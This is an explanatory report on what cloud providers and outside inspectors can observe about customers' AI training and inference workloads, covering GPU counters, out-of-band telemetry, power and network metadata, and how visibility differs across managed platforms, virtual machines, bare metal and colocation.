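# What cloud providers can technically observe about customer AI workloads

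## What does it mean to observe a workload without inspecting customer data?

Cloud providers rent out computing hardware, including AI accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs and TPUs that specialize in the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Suppose a provider has rented several thousand accelerators to one customer for three months. The customer might be training a new language model, running an existing one for paying users, or simulating the climate. The provider does not normally read the customer's code or data, but it knows how many machines the customer has, how long they have been on, how much power they draw, and how much traffic passes between them. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much the provider can infer from this information about what the machines are doing.

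A workload is any computing task that a customer runs on rented hardware. A provider can try to determine what kind of task it is and how much computation it uses. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, et al., 2024) calls these problems workload classification and compute accounting. A provider can solve either one without solving the other. If it cannot tell training from climate simulation, it can still calculate an upper limit on the number of operations a customer could have performed, and for nearly all customers that limit is far below what the largest models need. Even a perfect classifier that labeled every machine "training" would not show whether the customer had trained one very large model or forty small ones.

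In October 2023, US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations and called on American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above that threshold. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the government rescinded the order in January 2025. Researchers still use the number as a reference point, and the European Union's AI Act has its own training-compute threshold.

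### Training and inference

The basic unit of a data center is the node, a single server that usually holds several accelerators. Network links join nodes into a cluster, which can work on a single task.

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine what the model does. It proceeds in steps, each with four parts. In the forward pass, the model takes in a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts what comes next. The backward pass starts from the errors in those predictions and works back through the model's layers to calculate the gradients, which give the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would reduce the error. Each group of accelerators has processed only its own part of the batch, so the groups then combine their gradients (gradient synchronization).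 Finally, the optimizer uses the combined gradients to update the parameters.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that each training cycle takes about a second on a large cluster. It describes the cycle as alternating between heavy computation, when the chips draw a lot of power, and communication, when they draw less. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses a working definition that counts a five-second recording as training only if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, the update that ends the cycle. This is a natural criterion because the model changes at that update.

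Inference, the use of a trained model to produce outputs, runs only the forward pass. The model takes in a prompt and produces tokens without changing its weights, so there are no gradients to synchronize. Serving systems also add and drop user requests at every step, so Kimpson and colleagues model inference as a load that fluctuates irregularly. Pre-training (the first and usually longest training of a model, on a very large dataset) and fine-tuning (further training, usually on far less data) both use the full four-part step.

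### How a cluster shares the work

A large model does not fit on one accelerator, and training it on one would take far too long. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) discusses training a large language model across hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Developers can divide the work in several ways, and each produces its own pattern of communication.

Data parallelism gives every group of accelerators a full copy of the model and a different part of the batch. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters* explains that the copies must stay identical, so the groups combine their gradients at the end of every iteration, a step called gradient synchronization.

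Pipeline parallelism splits the model into consecutive blocks of layers and puts each block on different machines. Small portions of the batch move from block to block, as on an assembly line. Some chips sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains, and NVIDIA's *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) lists this idle time among the method's main drawbacks.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications within a model's layers between chips. The chips then have to exchange intermediate results constantly, and ALCF (2025), the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, says they are typically placed close together for this reason.

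Large training runs combine all three. A model too big for one chip must also be split for inference, so tensor and pipeline traffic can appear in both training and inference. Only gradient synchronization has no counterpart in inference.

### Six operations and two

The structure of the training step also gives a simple rule for the amount of computation. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 floating-point operations, or FLOP, the unit in which researchers count training compute. The backward pass needs two matrix products of the same size as the forward one: the first yields the gradient for the layer's own parameters, and the other carries the error back to the preceding layer. That costs another 4. The derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook,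 ends in the following approximations:

- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

These estimates hold up fairly well. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss language model, gives a detailed count of every major operation for a version with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. The total is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, and the rule gives 6.3 × 10^24, which is 6.5% less. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give developers the same formula for estimating their training compute, and the Commission asks only that the estimate be accurate to within 30%.

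The rule needs correcting for some models. It ignores attention, the operation that relates the tokens of a text to one another, and the compute attention requires grows faster than the length of the text. For a model whose internal vectors have about 8,000 entries, *How To Scale Your Model* calculates that attention takes as much compute as everything else together at around 64,000 tokens of context. Attention matters much less at ordinary lengths, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts it at about 2% of the total compute in pre-training. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the rule should include only the parameters active for each token.

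Another correction, for recomputation, matters more to someone measuring from outside. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results of the forward pass and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass would raise the compute from 6 to 8 FLOP per parameter per token. The Beam figures exclude this recomputation, and the European Commission lets developers exclude it too. A provider that managed to count every operation its chips performed could therefore get a total up to a third higher than a developer's honest figure.

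A provider's larger difficulty is that it does not know the number of parameters or tokens, so it has to estimate total compute from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. For a run at the threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Heim and colleagues estimated around 60,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators running for 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That looks too high. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion FLOP per second, so about 38,000 would be enough on the same assumptions. Hardware has since improved. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* reports a model with 2 trillion parameters running at 13 × 10^18 FLOP per second on 12,288 newer chips, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in 89 days. A customer who crosses the threshold today may therefore use about a third as many accelerators as one who crossed it on H100s.

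The two rules also show why a provider cannot distinguish a reportable training run from a heavily used chatbot by the total operation count alone. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 10^26 FLOP. Running that model for users takes the same amount once it has processed 50 trillion tokens.

### Content and metadata

The customer's code, training data, model weights and prompts are content. Metadata is what the provider learns from running the machines, namely rental hours, traffic volumes and telemetry (measurements of hardware use, such as power and temperature). Heim and colleagues found that services are typically designed so that providers cannot retain or inspect content. Providers access it only with the customer's permission, or when they must to keep a cluster working or comply with the law.

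A host sometimes knows what a workload is because it works with the customer directly. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre hosted the Apertus training run. The centre's staff and the model's developers fixed storage bottlenecks and unstable network links together, so the centre did not need to infer anything from power readings. A commercial provider may know just as much about a large customer that asks for engineering help, but it has to rely on inference when customers don't share what they are running.

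For those customers, metadata can at best show that a large training run is happening, not what the model is learning. Heim and colleagues consider it currently impossible to verify, without looking directly at code or data, whether the training data include, say, biological sequences or whether the developer has run a particular safety test.

But Heim and colleagues warn that some metadata could itself expose details of a customer's data, and the research they cite on classifying workloads suggests how. Classifiers using node-level readings from a public MIT dataset of more than 3,000 accelerator workloads told ten model architectures apart with 95% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2022 experiment in which Maia and colleagues worked out the structure of a neural network from the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable. A company may well regard its model's architecture as a trade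 secret. Observing a workload "without inspecting customer data" is therefore a matter of degree, ranging from a monthly bill, which reveals almost nothing about a model's design, to a fine-grained trace of chip activity, which may reveal a good deal.

### Who is watching whom

Studies of this subject often mix two situations. In one, a cloud provider watches a tenant who rents its machines. In the other, an outside inspector, such as a regulator or a treaty organization, watches a data center operator it does not trust. Rahman and Tajdari test a single classifier with both situations in mind, but they distinguish them by what the watched party controls. A tenant controls its own software but not the host operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor, which is the program that divides a physical machine among customers. An operator controls the entire software stack.

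A provider can generally trust its own measurements, because even a tenant that gives a false name can hardly change the machine-hours on its bill or the readings on the provider's power meters. To make those measurements misleading, the tenant would have to alter the workload itself so that accurate readings resemble those of another task, and Heim and colleagues expect that to slow the work down.

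An inspector lacks this assurance. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone with privileged access to the host machine can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no sealed log. Rahman and Tajdari's results for operators therefore hold only if the hardware prevents the operator from disabling or falsifying the counters and from feeding invented readings to the monitor, neither of which software alone can guarantee.

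Alternatively, inspectors could bring their own equipment. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose network taps, which record data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which measure quantities such as power. Both sides would vet the designs, and the inspector would rely on a trusted supply chain and on enclosures that reveal tampering. In Kimpson's experiment, the verifier owns the current probe, and the operator may run any software but cannot touch the probe. Kimpson and colleagues class taps with the channels that require trust in the operator's hardware or staff, but Baker and colleagues think vetted taps could work. They concede that the most thorough version would require redesigning the hardware next to the chips.

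| Reading | Provider watching a tenant | Inspector watching an operator |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, bills, machine-hours | Reliable, as the provider's own records | Depends on the operator's honesty |
| Chip counters | Reliable where the provider controls the host software | Unreliable unless the hardware prevents forgery |
| Network traffic | Reliable when it comes from the provider's own switches | Needs a vetted tap; reading the data also requires that it be unencrypted or that the inspector have the key |
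| Power | Reliable | Reliable when the inspector owns and secures the meter |

Monfared and colleagues distinguish four intermediate cases, according to whether an observer can trust the host machine, the GPU, a protected area within them, or nothing. For the last case, they replace counters with computing puzzles that the GPU must solve within a time limit. If the GPU is busy with something else, its answers tend to come late. Late answers can show that the GPU is occupied, but they don't identify the task.

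An inspector can also watch a cloud provider while the provider watches its tenants. Baker and colleagues argue that a provider can reasonably be expected to notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an international body would, so a provider that failed to report one might be complicit. This argument is weaker when the provider and developer are the same firm or close partners, which Heim and colleagues said was the case for the most advanced AI research in 2024. The provider's records are then in effect the developer's own, and a regulator who wants to use them is in the same position as the outside inspector.

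## What do providers routinely record about GPU machines?

A provider first records a customer's name and payment card. Heim and colleagues sorted the records a provider could keep into five layers, the deepest being the customer's own code. For each layer, they asked whether providers already collect the information and whether a customer could falsify it. They relied on the privacy policies of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and three smaller firms, and on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

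| Layer | Examples | Did providers collect it in 2024? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster | Power, traffic between nodes | Yes | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node | Activity of accelerators and their memory | Some did | Only by changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
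| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Unclear |

The node row is the least settled. A longer table in the paper's appendix lists accelerator and memory activity as data that providers already collect, but that is difficult to obtain on bare metal (a whole server rented without the provider's virtualization software). It describes counting operations by number format as an unusual degree of monitoring for an individual customer. The interviewees said that providers often use cluster and node readings to understand workloads and optimize their services. Six interviews can't establish how common this is, and much depends on whether the measuring instrument is inside or outside the customer's system.

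The appendix also lists whether the model's weights in memory are changing. This would come closest to showing whether a machine is training, because weights change only in training. Heim and colleagues judged that providers had no way of observing these changes.

### Counters on the chip

NVIDIA's GPUs have built-in counters that track their activity, and the driver, the software an operating system uses to control the chip, passes on the counts. NVML, NVIDIA's management library, supplies basic readings such as power, clock speed and "GPU utilization". Most engineers see these through nvidia-smi, a command-line program. DCGM, NVIDIA's tool for managing data center GPUs, adds more detailed counters.

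"GPU utilization" is a misleading name. NVIDIA's *nvmlUtilization_t* reference page defines it as the percentage of the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a GPU program) was running. A kernel may use only a small part of the chip. An A100 has 108 streaming multiprocessors, the units that run kernels. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of an 89-node university cluster, points out that a job using just one of them can show up as 100% utilization. A kernel that is only waiting for data from another machine also counts as running.

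Two of DCGM's counters measure GPU use more accurately, and the Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* defines both. "SM activity" is the share of clock cycles in which a multiprocessor has at least one group of threads active. The job above would score just under 1% on this measure. But threads waiting for memory still count as active, so a high score doesn't prove that the chip is calculating much. "Tensor activity" is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, are at work. It is the more useful counter for language models because matrix multiplication accounts for nearly all their arithmetic.

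Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, showed how an operator can turn tensor activity into an estimate of arithmetic without touching the customer's code. A chip does less per second when it runs below its maximum clock speed, which it often does to limit heat and power. The estimate therefore needs one correction:

share of peak arithmetic rate ≈ tensor activity × (actual clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

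If the tensor cores of an H100 are busy for 40% of cycles and the clock averages 1,350 MHz against a maximum of 1,830 MHz, the chip is working at about 30% of its peak rate. The peak for 16-bit numbers is 989 trillion operations per second, so the chip is performing roughly 290 trillion per second.

Engineers at NVIDIA compared this estimate with the figures that the training software reported for 608 jobs on one of the company's clusters. The two differed by 6.2 percentage points on average, and by less than 5 in every group of jobs that used 768 or more GPUs. Some of the largest gaps came from mistakes in the software's calculation. For one job, the software reported 54% of peak while the estimate from the counters was 26%, because the software had misjudged the size of some of the model's layers. The corrected figure was 18%, so the counter-based estimate was also too high, though by far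 less. This is encouraging for providers, because the agreement was best for the largest jobs, which are run by the customers most likely to cross a reporting threshold.

A provider would still need to know which number format the customer uses. The tensor counter records busy cycles regardless of format, but an H100 performs twice as many operations per cycle with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same reading could mean 290 trillion or 580 trillion operations per second. The estimate also doesn't show why throughput is low. When it was low for a robotics model on 256 GPUs, the team had to record a detailed trace of the program to find the cause. The tensor cores were idle for most of each training step because someone had left a debugging option on.

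What these readings reveal depends partly on how often the operator takes them. NVML updates its utilization figure every sixth of a second to every second, depending on the chip. DCGM supplies its activity counters once a second by default and every 100 milliseconds at the fastest, according to NVIDIA's documentation. But DCGM Exporter, the usual tool for gathering DCGM readings across a fleet, collects them every 30 seconds by default, according to NVIDIA's *Collecting GPU Telemetry*. Its standard set of readings includes tensor and memory activity, according to NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics*. Some operators sample even less often. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) used four weeks of production data with one reading a minute. A training step on a large cluster usually takes seconds, so a 30-second average blends several steps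 together. It can show that the chips are working hard, but not the timing of individual steps.

These tools also have to run where the driver runs, which on a rented machine is often the customer's side. *MaLV-OS* (2025) calls passthrough the most widely used way of providing GPUs in public clouds. Passthrough assigns the physical GPU directly to the customer's virtual machine, so the driver runs there too. The provider may then be unable to read the GPU's counters unless the customer installs a monitoring program. Access differs on other hardware. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* marks engine usage as readable from the hypervisor but the chip's accumulated energy use as readable only on bare metal.

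### Instruments outside the customer's system

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor and network connection, and administrators use it to restart the server, update its firmware and check its health, even when the main operating system has crashed. It doesn't need the customer's driver or cooperation. Redfish is the standard interface to these controllers. NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* lists what the controller of a DGX B300, a recent AI server, makes available, including the hardware inventory, component health, event logs, the GPU power limit, and sensors for temperature, power and cooling. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, the company's power-management software uses Redfish to collect power and performance data from its servers, from the DGX H100 to the GB300 generation.

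Server temperature and power are typically recorded less often than chip counters. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel and Li, 2026) uses one-minute readings from management controllers, job schedulers and power distribution units in a production computing cluster. At that resolution, temperature and power can show that a server has been under heavy load for weeks, but not what the load was, because other work, such as a climate simulation, also heats the chips.

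Network switches count the bytes, packets and errors that pass through each port, and operators commonly read the totals every few seconds or minutes. A port's total shows how much a node sends and receives. The operator needs flow records to learn which nodes are exchanging data. These list the source, destination and size of a sample of the traffic. The port totals and flow records come from the provider's own equipment, so the customer can't switch them off. Neither covers traffic between accelerators inside one server, which travels over separate links such as NVIDIA's NVLink. The monitoring software for NVIDIA's GB200 racks includes measurements of NVLink, circuits, power shelves and cooling, according to NVIDIA's manual.

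A switch can also mirror traffic, sending a copy of every packet to a separate machine for analysis. Mirroring captures exact timing, but the copies include the customer's data unless the provider keeps only the packet headers, which contain the addresses. Mirroring one fully loaded link of 400 gigabits per second, a speed now common in training clusters, would produce more than 4 petabytes a day. Mirroring is therefore better suited to brief investigations than to routine records.

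Providers meter traffic to and from the internet, often for billing. Heim and colleagues note that providers measure all data entering and leaving a cluster and charge for some of it. Storage services also measure how much data a customer stores, reads and writes. These records show volumes and times, but not what the files contain. A terabyte written to storage every few hours may be a saved copy of a model in training or the output of a simulation.

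Power meters are the instruments furthest from the customer's workload. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) contrasts NVML and DCGM, which give the power of individual GPUs, with management controllers and rack power units, which give only coarse readings of the power drawn from the wall. A rack meter's total includes fans, processors and network cards, and it can't separate the power used by two customers who share the rack. Heim and colleagues describe an EU rule that requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report figures such as energy consumption and data traffic, as totals for a whole site.

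### Why operators want the readings

Large training jobs fail often. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compiles figures from several companies. Microsoft reported a failure every 45 minutes in its large GPU clusters, and Meta counted 419 interruptions in 54 days while pre-training Llama 3, or nearly eight a day. ByteDance, where Deng and several colleagues worked, saw at least one a day. Because the accelerators wait for one another at every step, one faulty chip can stall thousands. In one case, every machine in a job froze at almost the same moment, and none reported an error. The engineers could reproduce the fault only after running a test model on several machines for more than six hours.

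ByteDance built tracing into NCCL, the library that GPUs use to exchange data. The system detected trouble within 15 seconds in 90% of cases. It records which GPUs are communicating, which operation they are using and how much data they are exchanging, which is close to a description of the training run. ByteDance can do this because it controls both the training software and the machines. A cloud provider would have to persuade its customers to use a modified library.

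*Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba had 80 serious slowdowns in 18 months on a deployment of 100,000 GPUs, and that diagnosing one could take a team of engineers a month. Alibaba Cloud tests its machines before handing them to a customer, but that can't catch faults that develop later. Microsoft runs a test suite periodically, but it takes hours and the machine must be taken out of service. Chen and colleagues therefore built a monitor, Unveil, that takes about 400 readings from each host every 100 milliseconds, covering processors, memory, network, storage and GPUs. It slowed a test job by about 1%.

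Unveil is good evidence that detailed monitoring without the customer's help adds little overhead. It is weaker evidence about what public clouds can see today, because Chen and colleagues did not test it in one. They mostly ran jobs in containers, a lighter form of isolation in which the customer's software shares the host's GPU driver. With passthrough, many of the GPU readings would be unavailable to the provider.

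Capacity planning also gives operators a commercial reason, apart from any regulation, to distinguish training from inference. A data center has a fixed power supply, and most servers rarely draw their maximum, so operators install more servers than the supply could feed at full load. *Lit Silicon* (2025) notes that this works well for inference but that there is less room to do it with training, which uses nearly all its allotted power. An operator that misjudges the mix of the two may have to slow its customers' machines.

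Wasted GPU time is also expensive. In a review of some of NVIDIA's internal clusters, Pedersen and colleagues found that training jobs averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, against the 35–50% that the company considers healthy. Only about a fifth of the workloads reported their own efficiency, so nobody knew where the rest of the time was going. A cloud provider loses less from this waste, since it charges for the hours whether or not the customer uses them well.

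### Who analyzes the data, and how long it lasts

Providers can collect these readings without examining them customer by customer. Fault-detection systems are designed to discount the effects of the workload. Kadel and Li's system uses information about each job to separate real faults from changes that the workload explains, and reports only the faults to the operator. Unveil compares each machine with its own recent measurements, so it works on any job without identifying it. A provider could use the same measurements to classify workloads, but it would need different software, labeled examples, and a link between each machine and the account that rented it, which the billing system already contains.

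Inside a single organization, people routinely link machine readings to particular jobs. NVIDIA's researchers can see the estimated efficiency of each of their jobs on a dashboard. At a large academic cluster, *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) combined per-second readings of GPU power, activity and network traffic with records from the job scheduler. The study acknowledges the privacy concerns of the cluster's users. Heim and colleagues cite published research from the commercial providers Google, Microsoft and Alibaba on how they analyze their clusters, some of it with public datasets. Heim and colleagues also advise any provider that wants to measure customers' compute this way to explain in its terms of service how it will collect, store and use the data.

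The least public information is available on retention and staff access. Heim and colleagues found that providers typically keep records for as long as the law or their own business requires, under rules that vary with the records' sensitivity, and typically audit employees' access to customer data, tracking who viewed it, when, and with what authorization. These descriptions are general, and the safeguards for content may not cover a log of chip temperatures. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of Aegis, Alibaba Cloud's diagnosis system, withheld its full list of measurements for confidentiality.

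Storage costs probably limit how long providers keep detailed readings. Unveil produced about 6 gigabytes of data a day on a machine with two GPUs. At that rate, 1,500 servers would generate around 800 terabytes over a 90-day training run, and servers with eight GPUs would generate more. Taking one reading a minute instead of ten a second would reduce the 800 terabytes to less than 1.5. An investigator who asks about a training run months later will probably find only the bills and some coarse averages, unless someone had a reason to keep the rest.

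## How does visibility change with the service the customer buys?

How many of these records a provider has depends on how much of the machine it controls. On a managed machine-learning platform, the customer submits a job, and the provider's software sets up the machines and runs the job. A customer who rents virtual machines gets its own operating system, but the provider still runs the servers and the virtualization software underneath. A bare-metal customer gets the whole server without that software. In colocation, the customer owns the servers and rents only space, power and cooling.

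A training job on 1,000 H100s, in 125 nodes of eight, would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations in 90 days at 34% of peak speed. That is less than 3% of the former US reporting threshold. The table shows what the operator can see of this job under each arrangement.

| | Managed platform | Virtual machines | Bare metal | Colocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The job itself | Submitted as training, with start, end and node count | 125 rented machines | 125 rented machines | Floor space and a power contract |
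| Software and logs | Container image and libraries; logs if the customer asks for help | Only what the customer shares | Only what the customer shares | Nothing |
| GPU counters, read through the driver | Possible, as the platform prepares the machines | Only through an agent in the customer's system | Only through an agent in the customer's system | Nothing |
| GPU readings from outside the customer's system | Yes, on recent machines | Yes, on recent machines | Yes, on recent machines | Nothing |
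| Traffic between nodes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Power | Down to the server or GPU | Down to the server or GPU | Down to the server or GPU | By rack, circuit or building |

Visibility drops sharply when the customer moves from a managed platform to virtual machines, and again from bare metal to colocation. It drops only slightly from virtual machines to bare metal, at least on recent hardware.

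### Managed platforms

One well-documented case is Platform-X, which a large cloud company runs for hundreds of internal users and partner firms. *L4* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 428 reports of failed training jobs there. The jobs used 941 accelerators on average, close to the size of the example. To start a job, a user requests nodes and storage and specifies the libraries and the container image, a package that holds the program and the software it depends on. The platform then allocates the hardware, prepares the software and loads the model and data from remote storage. Jiang and colleagues say this process closely resembles that of Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI, two public services.

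When a customer submits a job as training, the provider hardly needs to classify it. The label could be wrong, since a container can hold any program, but the provider can compare it with the power and traffic readings.

A provider can learn more when a job fails, because a user who wants help files a report describing the job, its hardware and its software, and uploads the training logs. Engineers had to work through logs by hand in 90% of the cases. Jiang and colleagues could also report the models' average size, 72.8 billion parameters. Model size is one of the two numbers a provider needs to calculate training compute and usually lacks. Requests for help are probably frequent. Meta's Llama 3 run, which used 16,384 GPUs, was interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per GPU, the 1,000-GPU job would stop about once every two days. However, engineers get the logs only when a user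 sends them, and colleagues and partner firms are probably more willing to send them than a public cloud's customers are.

Providers see less on some platforms of this kind. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also describes a Platform-X, but on this one tenants rent groups of GPU machines and start their own jobs on them. The provider's engineers know which machines each tenant rents, but they have to work out from traffic records which of them are working together on a job. A provider has a record of every job if it runs the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, but not if it leaves that to the tenant.

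### Virtual machines and the GPU's counters

With virtual machines, the provider starts with that list of 125 machines and the date they were switched on. It may not be able to read the GPU counters of large customers, because they normally rent whole GPUs by passthrough, which gives the customer's virtual machine direct control of the chip.

The provider can't read a passthrough GPU's metrics through the driver. According to NVIDIA's *Monitoring GPU Performance*, the hypervisor cannot monitor a GPU in passthrough, and only the virtual machine using it can. An administrator who runs nvidia-smi on the host won't see the GPU listed because, as NVIDIA explains, only the driver inside the customer's machine has access to the chip. The host's monitoring tools have to release the GPU first, so Kubernetes' *KubeVirt VFIO GPU passthrough* recommends switching off DCGM on the host. Broadcom's *Virtual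 machine not utilizing attached NVIDIA GPUs despite hardware visibility* describes the same division of control in VMware's software, where the hypervisor only presents the GPU and the customer's operating system and drivers control its use from then on.

Providers therefore offer agents, small monitoring programs that run inside the customer's machine. Google Cloud recommends one that reads GPU utilization and memory. Its newer agent for TPUs, described in the company's *Stop Training Blind*, also runs on the customer's side. *Monitoring GPUs on Compute Cloud virtual machines*, from the GPU cloud Nebius, asks customers to install two programs. One exports the readings, and the other sends them to Nebius' monitoring system, where they also help its support staff. A customer who installs neither program sends no readings this way.

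On recent machines, though, the provider can also collect metrics without going through the customer's system. *GCE GPU monitoring guide*, by abhijithmp and Abhay_Ketkar, distinguishes "in-band" metrics, which agents gather inside the customer's machine, from "out-of-band" metrics, which Google collects from the infrastructure underneath. Google Cloud's *Monitor Compute Engine instances and Slurm clusters* lists the metrics available to customers, which include each GPU's power, temperature, and total busy time, and whether its multiprocessors are active. Other metrics count the bytes that machines exchange within and between groups of neighboring machines.

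The readings probably come from each server's baseboard management controller. NVIDIA's manual for GB200 racks lists measurements with almost the same names among those the controller may supply. It also lists some that Google's list lacks, including the NVLink traffic of each GPU and the share of time the tensor cores are active, which NVIDIA's engineers used to estimate arithmetic on their own clusters. The manual has separate entries for 16-bit, 64-bit and integer matrix operations but none for 8-bit floating-point numbers, so the uncertainty over number formats may remain. NVIDIA warns that the available measurements change with hardware and firmware. Where the controller does supply tensor activity, the provider can see how hard the chips are calculating even with passthrough.

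With passthrough, what the provider can see depends on the hardware. On older servers, a provider without an agent may know little more than that the GPUs are drawing power, while on the newest it may have most of what the customer's own monitoring would show. Google offers its out-of-band GPU metrics only on six recent machine types and only for reserved capacity. That excludes spot machines, the cheap spare capacity that a provider can take back at short notice. A customer who needs 1,000 GPUs for three months is likely to reserve them, so the metrics cover the customers who matter most here.

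Google also collects information that comes closer to describing the job. A library called CoMMA gathers telemetry from NCCL, the GPUs' communication library, and abhijithmp and Abhay_Ketkar report that it is on by default. Google uses the telemetry to find "stragglers", slow nodes that hold up an entire job. Unless a customer turns CoMMA off, Google gets data similar to ByteDance's traces. Google Cloud also lets customers set up a metric for productive time, such as time spent on forward and backward passes. Customers who use it for a training job in effect disclose to Google that they are training.

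The host keeps control of a shared GPU, which NVIDIA's vGPU software divides among several virtual machines. According to NVIDIA, the provider can then use the host to see each customer's share of the chip every second and the names of the programs using it. But NVIDIA doesn't support DCGM with vGPU, so the finer counters may be missing or read zero. The example job would rent whole chips, so this mostly applies to small customers.

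### Designs that keep the provider's staff out

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its virtual machines on the Nitro System, a combination of dedicated hardware and software that does most of the work of a conventional hypervisor. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read a virtual machine's memory or open customer data in encrypted storage. Maintenance staff can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) quotes the company extending this promise to data that customers send to accelerators on machines including its P5 type, which uses H100s. AWS says Nitro also underlies its bare-metal service.

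The promise covers content, not metadata, so it doesn't rule out AWS knowing what its customers' GPUs are doing. AWS also says Nitro continuously monitors hardware and firmware. According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, Nitro's components never start communication, but they do answer defined commands and return results. Those results could include GPU power or activity without breaking the promise, though AWS doesn't say in these descriptions whether they do. The design prevents an employee from copying a customer's model out of memory, but it doesn't prevent the company from measuring the power use of the server that holds the model.

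*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes how Amazon, Microsoft and Google all restrict access to customer data by policy as well as by encryption. It also distinguishes between content and metadata under US constitutional law. A government could probably require providers to report objective measures such as processing power used or training duration, but forcing them to open customers' encrypted data might be unconstitutional.

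### Bare metal

On bare metal, the provider has no hypervisor to measure how busy the server's main processors are, and the customer controls the entire operating system. The provider loses less visibility than one might expect, because the customer already controlled the GPU driver under passthrough.

A provider that rents out bare-metal servers keeps control of their management controllers. NVIDIA offers cloud companies software that prepares these servers for tenants and locks the tenants out of the controller. Many of the servers also contain a DPU, a network card with its own processor. The provider programs the DPU to keep tenants' networks apart, and may also be able to use it to take measurements inside a server whose operating system the provider can't enter. NVIDIA's software also cleans the server between tenants, so an investigator who arrives after the rental has ended probably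 won't find the customer's files.

The provider's network switches can't count NVLink traffic inside an ordinary server. In GB200 and GB300 racks, however, NVLink connects up to 72 GPUs through its own switches, and NVIDIA's software collects telemetry from each switch. The constant exchanges between GPUs in tensor parallelism, which used to be invisible from outside the server, now pass through equipment that the provider may manage. A provider of bare metal on these racks may therefore see more of a training job than a provider of virtual machines on older servers.

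These documents describe what NVIDIA's software can do, and a provider may use other tools or discard the readings. In 2024, Heim and colleagues listed accelerator activity as hard to obtain on bare metal. Google's out-of-band metrics now cover both bare metal and virtual machines on the supported types, which suggests the 2024 finding is becoming outdated for the newest hardware.

### Colocation

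A colocation customer owns the servers, controllers, network cards and switches. It also connects the servers with its own cables, so gradient synchronization traffic never passes through the provider's equipment. The provider may sell the customer an internet connection and measure the traffic through it. If the customer buys its connection from a telecom company instead, the provider may know only how many network lines enter the room.

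The landlord can still observe mostly power and cooling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the GPUs in the example could need 700 kilowatts, plus power for the processors, memory and fans. The landlord has to know roughly how much power the customer will need before the equipment arrives, because it must supply the electricity and remove the heat. It can therefore tell that the customer runs dense computing equipment, and its staff may see the server model when they help install it or replace a part. To learn what the equipment is computing, the landlord would need to record how power changes from second to second, a method that researchers have begun to test on whole data centers.

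### Resellers and leased sites

In the cases so far, the company that rented out the machines also knew who the customer was. This changes if the customer in the example goes through a reseller, which buys capacity from a cloud company and sells it under its own name. The reseller then has the customer's name, contract and payments, while the cloud company has the readings from the controllers and switches and a billing account in the reseller's name. If the cloud company rents space in a colocation building, the landlord has a power record in the cloud company's name and may never have heard of the reseller.

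The cloud company can then overestimate or underestimate a customer's size. It sees one large account when a reseller divides 1,000 GPUs among forty small firms, and several modest accounts when one developer buys from several resellers. Traffic records help with the first problem because GPUs used by unrelated customers normally don't exchange data. LLMPrism sorts GPUs into jobs on this basis, and a cloud company could use the same method to tell forty small jobs from one large one. The records wouldn't give it the customers' names.

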